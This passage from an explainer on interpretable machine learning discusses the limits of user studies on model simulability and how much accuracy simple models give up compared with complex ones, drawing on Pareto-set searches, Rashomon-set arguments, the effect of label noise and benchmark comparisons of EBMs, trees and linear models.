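Lage and colleagues asked people to check recommendations against rules that were always right. Catching an error in a model is harder, because a person has to notice a mistake in the rules themselves.

None of these experiments varied interaction strength, the number of bends in a feature's effect, or the number of features that decide a single case. The results therefore don't establish that a model without interactions is easier to simulate, though that is reasonable to expect. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested another computed score, for how correct an explanation is, and found that differences in correctness didn't necessarily lead to differences in how well people predicted a model's behaviour.

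The models were also small. The experiments compared two features with eight, or two lines of rules with ten, and Slack and colleagues dropped a dataset with ten features after a pilot study because the task took too long. Nobody can safely extrapolate from these results to a model with 81 features or a circuit with 100 nodes. People probably wouldn't understand those better than the small models, but the simplicity measures might matter more, or differently, at that scale.

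Most participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task for a small fee. A flat payment rewards people for finishing quickly, which might exaggerate their dislike of anything slow. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because the others got too many practice questions wrong, so their results describe people who were already fairly good with rules. Slack and colleagues did not screen for skill, and suspect that some participants never understood the arithmetic tasks.

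Professionals might give different results. An estate agent would probably not need a red message to notice three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment. A doctor who used the same formula for years could learn it by heart, but might also stop checking it. In the only comparison here that involved professionals, finance workers and AI researchers preferred different forms of the same model, so a result from one group may not apply to the other.

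Slack and colleagues argue that even simple tasks have real-world counterparts. For example, a defence lawyer might need to check that a client's risk score was calculated correctly and argue how it would change if one fact were different. They treat success at such tasks as a minimum requirement. If people can't work out a model's output with a clear diagram and a calculator, it would be hard to call the model interpretable for them. But people who succeed at these tasks may still miss a serious mistake, as people shown the two-feature apartment formula did.

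## What does simplicity cost in accuracy?

The apartment model predicted prices no better with eight features than with two. On other data, a simple model can have twice the error of a complex one. To find out how simplicity affects accuracy on a given dataset, researchers train many models and compare their accuracy with one or more measures of complexity.

### Models that can't improve without a sacrifice

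A single model is rarely best on every measure. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto set. Switching between models in this set can improve one measure only by worsening another.

Molnar and colleagues searched for such models on records of 4,870 white wines. Each wine had 11 features, such as alcohol and residual sugar, and a quality rating from 0 to 10. Over 500 rounds, they tried six types of model with different settings, aiming for a low average error, few features (NF), weak interactions (IAS) and simple main effects (MEC). They found 27 models that no other model dominated, with errors from 0.41 to 0.63 rating points. The table shows four of them.

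| Model | Error | NF | IAS | MEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 269 trees, up to 8 levels deep | 0.41 | 11 | 0.64 | 4.2 |
| Sum of 98 trees, up to 3 levels deep | 0.52 | 11 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| Support vector machine | 0.58 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Single tree | 0.59 | 4 | 0.20 | 2 |

A model with an error of 0.60, five features and the same IAS and MEC as the single tree would not be in the set, because the tree would dominate it.

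The support vector machine behaves almost exactly like a weighted sum of the features, and its error is 41% higher than the lowest. But removing interactions may not account for the whole increase. Molnar and colleagues picked this model because it had the lowest error of those with straight-line effects. A sum of curves might have a lower error, though not below 0.52, the lowest for any model with an IAS of 0.2 or less.

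Using few features probably reduces accuracy by less than the single tree's results suggest. The tree had the lowest error of any model with seven features or fewer, but the search had no direct way to remove features from the other types of model. A sum of many trees tends to use every feature available, so the search may never have tried such a model on only the best four features.

### A search that also chooses the features

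In *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Schneider, Bischl and Thomas made feature selection part of the search. Each candidate sorts the features into groups. The model ignores the first group. Features in any other group may interact with each other but not with features outside the group, and a setting for each group can force the model's predictions to be monotone in that group's features. XGBoost then trains a model under these restrictions. The search starts with 100 candidates and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones.

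They tested this on twenty yes-or-no prediction tasks with between 4 and 970 features, repeating each search ten times. For comparison, they trained four other types of model, including the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up a curve for each feature and a limited number of two-feature terms, and the elastic net, a linear model with a penalty on its coefficients. They tuned all but the random forest for accuracy alone. The table shows how often the search found a model that dominated the competitor on held-out data when compared on AUC, features, interactions and non-monotone features.

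| Competitor | Share of runs in which the search dominated it |
|---|---|
| Random forest, untuned | 81% |
| EBM | 46% |
| XGBoost | 40% |
| Elastic net | 30% |

In 40% of runs, the search found a model that was simpler than XGBoost's and at least as accurate. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because each search produced a set of models, only one of which had to match XGBoost's single model on the held-out data, and some would do so by luck.

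On the ozone task, accuracy falls as the model gets smaller. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, so the last column compares each model's gain over 0.5 with XGBoost's gain.

| Model | Features | Share of pairs that interact | AUC | Share of XGBoost's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the search | 1 | 0 | 0.802 | 73% |
| From the search | 5 | 0 | 0.878 | 91% |
| From the search | 32 | 0 | 0.895 | 95% |
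| From the search | 31 | 15% | 0.906 | 98% |
| Elastic net | 57 | 0 | 0.894 | 95% |
| EBM | 72 | 1% | 0.902 | 97% |
| XGBoost | 72 | 100% | 0.915 | 100% |

The five-feature model's loss of accuracy can look small or large, depending on how it is stated. The model keeps 91% of the gain, but it makes 44% more mistakes than XGBoost when ranking a high-ozone day against another day (12.2% of pairs, compared with 8.5%).

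According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), David Hand showed more than 15 years earlier that simple models often reach over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known collection of datasets. Whether the remaining gap matters depends on how serious a mistake would be.

On some tasks, the simpler models lost very little accuracy. For the philippine task, which has 308 features, the most accurate models from the search used on average 29% of the features and 11% of the possible interactions. Their AUC was 0.860, compared with 0.864 for XGBoost with access to all features and interactions.

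### Why accurate simple models may be common

In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) argue that when many different models are about equally good, a simple one is likely to be among them. They call the set of good models the Rashomon set, a term the statistician Leo Breiman took from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. The set contains every model in a family whose error on the training data is within a chosen margin of the lowest. If the best tree gets 10% of cases wrong and the margin is two percentage points, the set includes every tree that gets at most 12% wrong. The roughly 12,785 trees that McTavish and colleagues listed for people released from prison were a Rashomon set.

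The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of the family that belongs to the set. To see why a high ratio might help, imagine that the simple models are a random sample from the family. If the ratio is r and there are m simple models, then

chance that at least one simple model is good = 1 − (1 − r)^m

A ratio of 0.0053% is enough for a 99.5% chance if there are 100,000 simple models, but the ratio has to be 0.53% if there are only 1,000.

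Real simple models aren't a random sample, as the researchers acknowledge, so they also prove a more realistic version. It has three premises:

1. Models with similar predictions have similar errors.
2. Every good complex model has a simple model within some small distance of it, measured by how much their predictions differ.
3. The Rashomon set is large enough to contain a good model together with all the models within that distance of it.

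The simple model nearest to that good model must then be in the Rashomon set too. If several such neighbourhoods fit in the set without overlapping, the set contains at least that many simple models.

For example, suppose the best complex model of apartment prices has an average error of $100,000, and we accept anything up to $120,000. Another complex model has an average error of $110,000, and a short formula always comes within $10,000 of that model's predictions. The formula's average error is then at most $120,000, which is within our limit even if its predictions differ greatly from the best model's. A large Rashomon set helps because a simple model needs to resemble only one of the many good models in it.

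The argument depends heavily on the second premise, which can easily be false. If accurate predictions need ten features, no formula with two features will be close to any good model, even if there are many good models.

### Estimating the ratio on 38 datasets

Semenova, Rudin and Parr tested the idea on 38 datasets with between 3 and 784 features. They compared five learning algorithms, treating logistic regression and single decision trees as simple, and random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines as complex. They also estimated the Rashomon ratio among decision trees of depth 7, with a margin of five percentage points, by sampling 250,000 trees for each split of the data.

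Even their "large" ratios are only 10⁻³⁷% or 10⁻³⁸%, probably because of how the researchers sampled trees. A tree of depth 7 has 128 leaves, so there are 2¹²⁸ ways to label them yes or no. The researchers gave every leaf in a sampled tree the label that best fits the data, so each sampled tree stands for only one of those labellings. Even if every sampled tree were good, the estimated ratio would be 1/2¹²⁸, or 2.9 × 10⁻³⁷%. Dividing the published ratios by this number gives the share of sampled trees that were good.

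| Dataset | Rashomon ratio | Share of sampled trees that were good | Accuracy of the five algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Card | 2.9 × 10⁻³⁷% | about 100% | similar |
| Voting | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁷% | 75% | similar |
| Mammographic Masses | 1.4 × 10⁻³⁷% | 47% | similar |
| Banknote | 8.9 × 10⁻⁴¹% | 0.03% | similar |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | below 1.2 × 10⁻⁴²% | none | similar |
| Eye State | below 1.2 × 10⁻⁴²% | none | very different |

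When the ratio was large, the five algorithms always had training accuracies within about five percentage points of each other, and their models did about as well on new data as on the training data. But the algorithms sometimes had similar accuracies when the ratio was tiny, too. Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest an easy test based on this pattern. If several standard algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset, it is probably worth searching for a simpler model.

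The test is sensible, but a margin of five points is generous. If 80% of the answers in a dataset are no and the best model is 84% accurate, the Rashomon set includes a model that always answers no, which is as simple as a model can be but useless. The experiment also measured simplicity only by type of model. Logistic regression did well at telling handwritten 4s from 9s, but its features were 784 pixels, so few people would call the result simple.

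### The role of noise

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, makes the stronger claim that there is no trade-off between accuracy and simplicity when outcomes are noisy. An outcome is noisy if the features don't determine it, as when two patients with identical records fare differently. Rudin's example is a project to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using data going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The engineers could comment on the simpler model, and their comments helped fix problems in the data.

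Some arithmetic shows why noise brings models closer together. Suppose each yes-or-no label flips with probability ρ. A model with an error rate of e then has an error rate of

e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

If two models have error rates of 10% and 20%, and a fifth of the labels flip, their error rates become 26% and 32%. The gap shrinks from ten points to six, so the worse model is now within a seven-point margin of the better one.

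Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe a second effect from how people choose models. Noise makes a model's error on the training data a less reliable guide to its error on new data. Analysts notice this when they test on held-out data, and switch to a simpler family of models. On four real datasets, the best-performing tree depth in such tests decreased as the researchers added noise. They also found on 19 datasets that good models make up a larger fraction of a simpler family.

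That last result is weaker evidence than it may seem. "Good" here means close to the best model in the same family, so a high ratio among small trees doesn't mean that small trees match large ones. The argument also depends on the earlier step, in which the analyst switches to the simpler family only because it does at least as well on held-out data.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr found large Rashomon sets in some datasets with little noise, including the voting records in the table, so noise also isn't the whole explanation.

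Rudin accepts that tasks where the input determines the answer, such as recognising a chair in a photograph, are different. Very complex neural networks dominate image and language tasks. Weight-sparse transformers need a large amount of extra computing, which fits this view. The features matter too, because each column in a patient or loan record means something, so a rule using three columns can be useful, while a rule using three pixels is unlikely to recognise a chair.

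### Which simple models fall short

Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. Such models include sums of curves and carefully optimised decision trees. Rudin considers linear models too simple for most problems. For example, a linear model of reoffending that uses age has to change its score by the same amount for every year, whereas the real risk falls with age and then levels off.

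Molnar and colleagues compared seven types of model on four datasets. The table shows how much higher each simple model's mean squared error was than that of the most accurate of the seven.

| Dataset | Linear model | Sum of curves | Larger tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 7% | 15% | 30% |
| Bike rentals | 48% | 27% | 118% |
| Boston Housing | 77% | 34% | 80% |
| Superconductivity | 102% | 115% | 94% |

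Curves greatly reduced the error on bike rentals and house prices, but the squared error was still about 30% higher than the best, which means a typical error about 14% higher. Both outcomes are presumably noisy, so Rudin's claim seems too strong for this set of simple models. Simplicity reduced accuracy most on superconductivity, where one would expect less noise because the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting is a physical property.

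Newer sums of curves fit better than older ones. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) evaluated a new generation of them in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*. Billa and colleagues describe the results as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off, but point out that decision trees ranked surprisingly low on the paper's interpretability criteria.

*XNNTab* (December 2025) compared black-box models on seven datasets with models it classes as fully interpretable, including its own method, a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder. The scores are macro F1. For each class, F1 combines the share of that class's cases the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. Macro F1 is the average over all classes, and a perfect score is 1.

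| Dataset | XGBoost | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD | 0.815 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 |
| CH | 0.750 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.752 |
| CR | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 |
| SB | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 |
| CO | 0.942 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| GE | 0.638 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 |
| CA | 0.974 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 |

Logistic regression came within 0.04 of XGBoost on three datasets and was far behind on three others. Where it was far behind, a decision tree often did much better, as on CA. With the better of the two simple models on each dataset, the gap to XGBoost is below 0.05 on five of the seven. Trying only one kind of simple model can therefore greatly overstate how much accuracy is lost by keeping the model simple.

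On GE, XGBoost scored only 0.638, and the decision tree scored 0.19 lower. A low XGBoost score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the data is so noisy that all models do about equally well, and the difficulty of a task isn't a reliable guide to how much accuracy a simpler model loses.

XNNTab stayed within 0.02 of XGBoost on every dataset except CO. However, Billa and colleagues warn that researchers who introduce a method may unintentionally set up the comparison in its favour.

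### Differences among simple models

In January 2026, Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods on 216 datasets, of which 137 required predicting a number and 79 a yes or no. Their results show how much accuracy restricted interpretable models lose compared with more flexible ones. They tested the methods only against each other, so the results don't show how much accuracy simple models lose compared with a black box.

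When the task was to predict a number, EBMs ranked first, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Linear models and single trees were in the bottom group. In a direct comparison, symbolic regression's scores weren't significantly different from those of EBMs, even though its formulas stayed small. It did relatively worse on larger datasets, and Billa and colleagues suspect that favoring short formulas so strictly kept it from capturing finer patterns. All the methods performed about equally well when a single feature was strongly correlated with the outcome.

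On yes-or-no tasks, EBMs had a slight advantage and naive Bayes did badly, but the other methods' results overlapped too much to rank. Two models can give the same answer with different probabilities, so scoring only the answers could hide differences between them. Billa and colleagues therefore also scored the probabilities, and still found no clear ranking.

The lasso had fewer nonzero coefficients than ordinary linear regression, with no significant loss of accuracy. Adding squares and products of features to the lasso improved accuracy but greatly increased the number of terms.

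### The cost of finding a simple model

A simple, accurate model may exist but be hard to find. There are about 14 million ways to choose five of the 72 ozone features, before even deciding how to combine them. Semenova, Rudin and Parr note that finding the best sparse model is generally NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. Standard tree-building programs avoid this problem by choosing one split at a time and never revising earlier ones.

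Rudin blames this shortcut for trees' reputation as mediocre predictors. Breiman, who helped invent the best-known program of this kind, gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin objects that the B reflects the limits of the program, which may miss better trees. According to Rudin, newer programs can find accurate, sparse trees in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

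In the comparison by Billa and colleagues, the optimised trees had far fewer nodes than the standard ones but were slightly less accurate, at least with trees of at most six levels and five minutes of training. Optimisation also took about a hundred times as long. The extra time matters little for a model that a hospital will use for years, but it matters more if the model needs frequent retraining.
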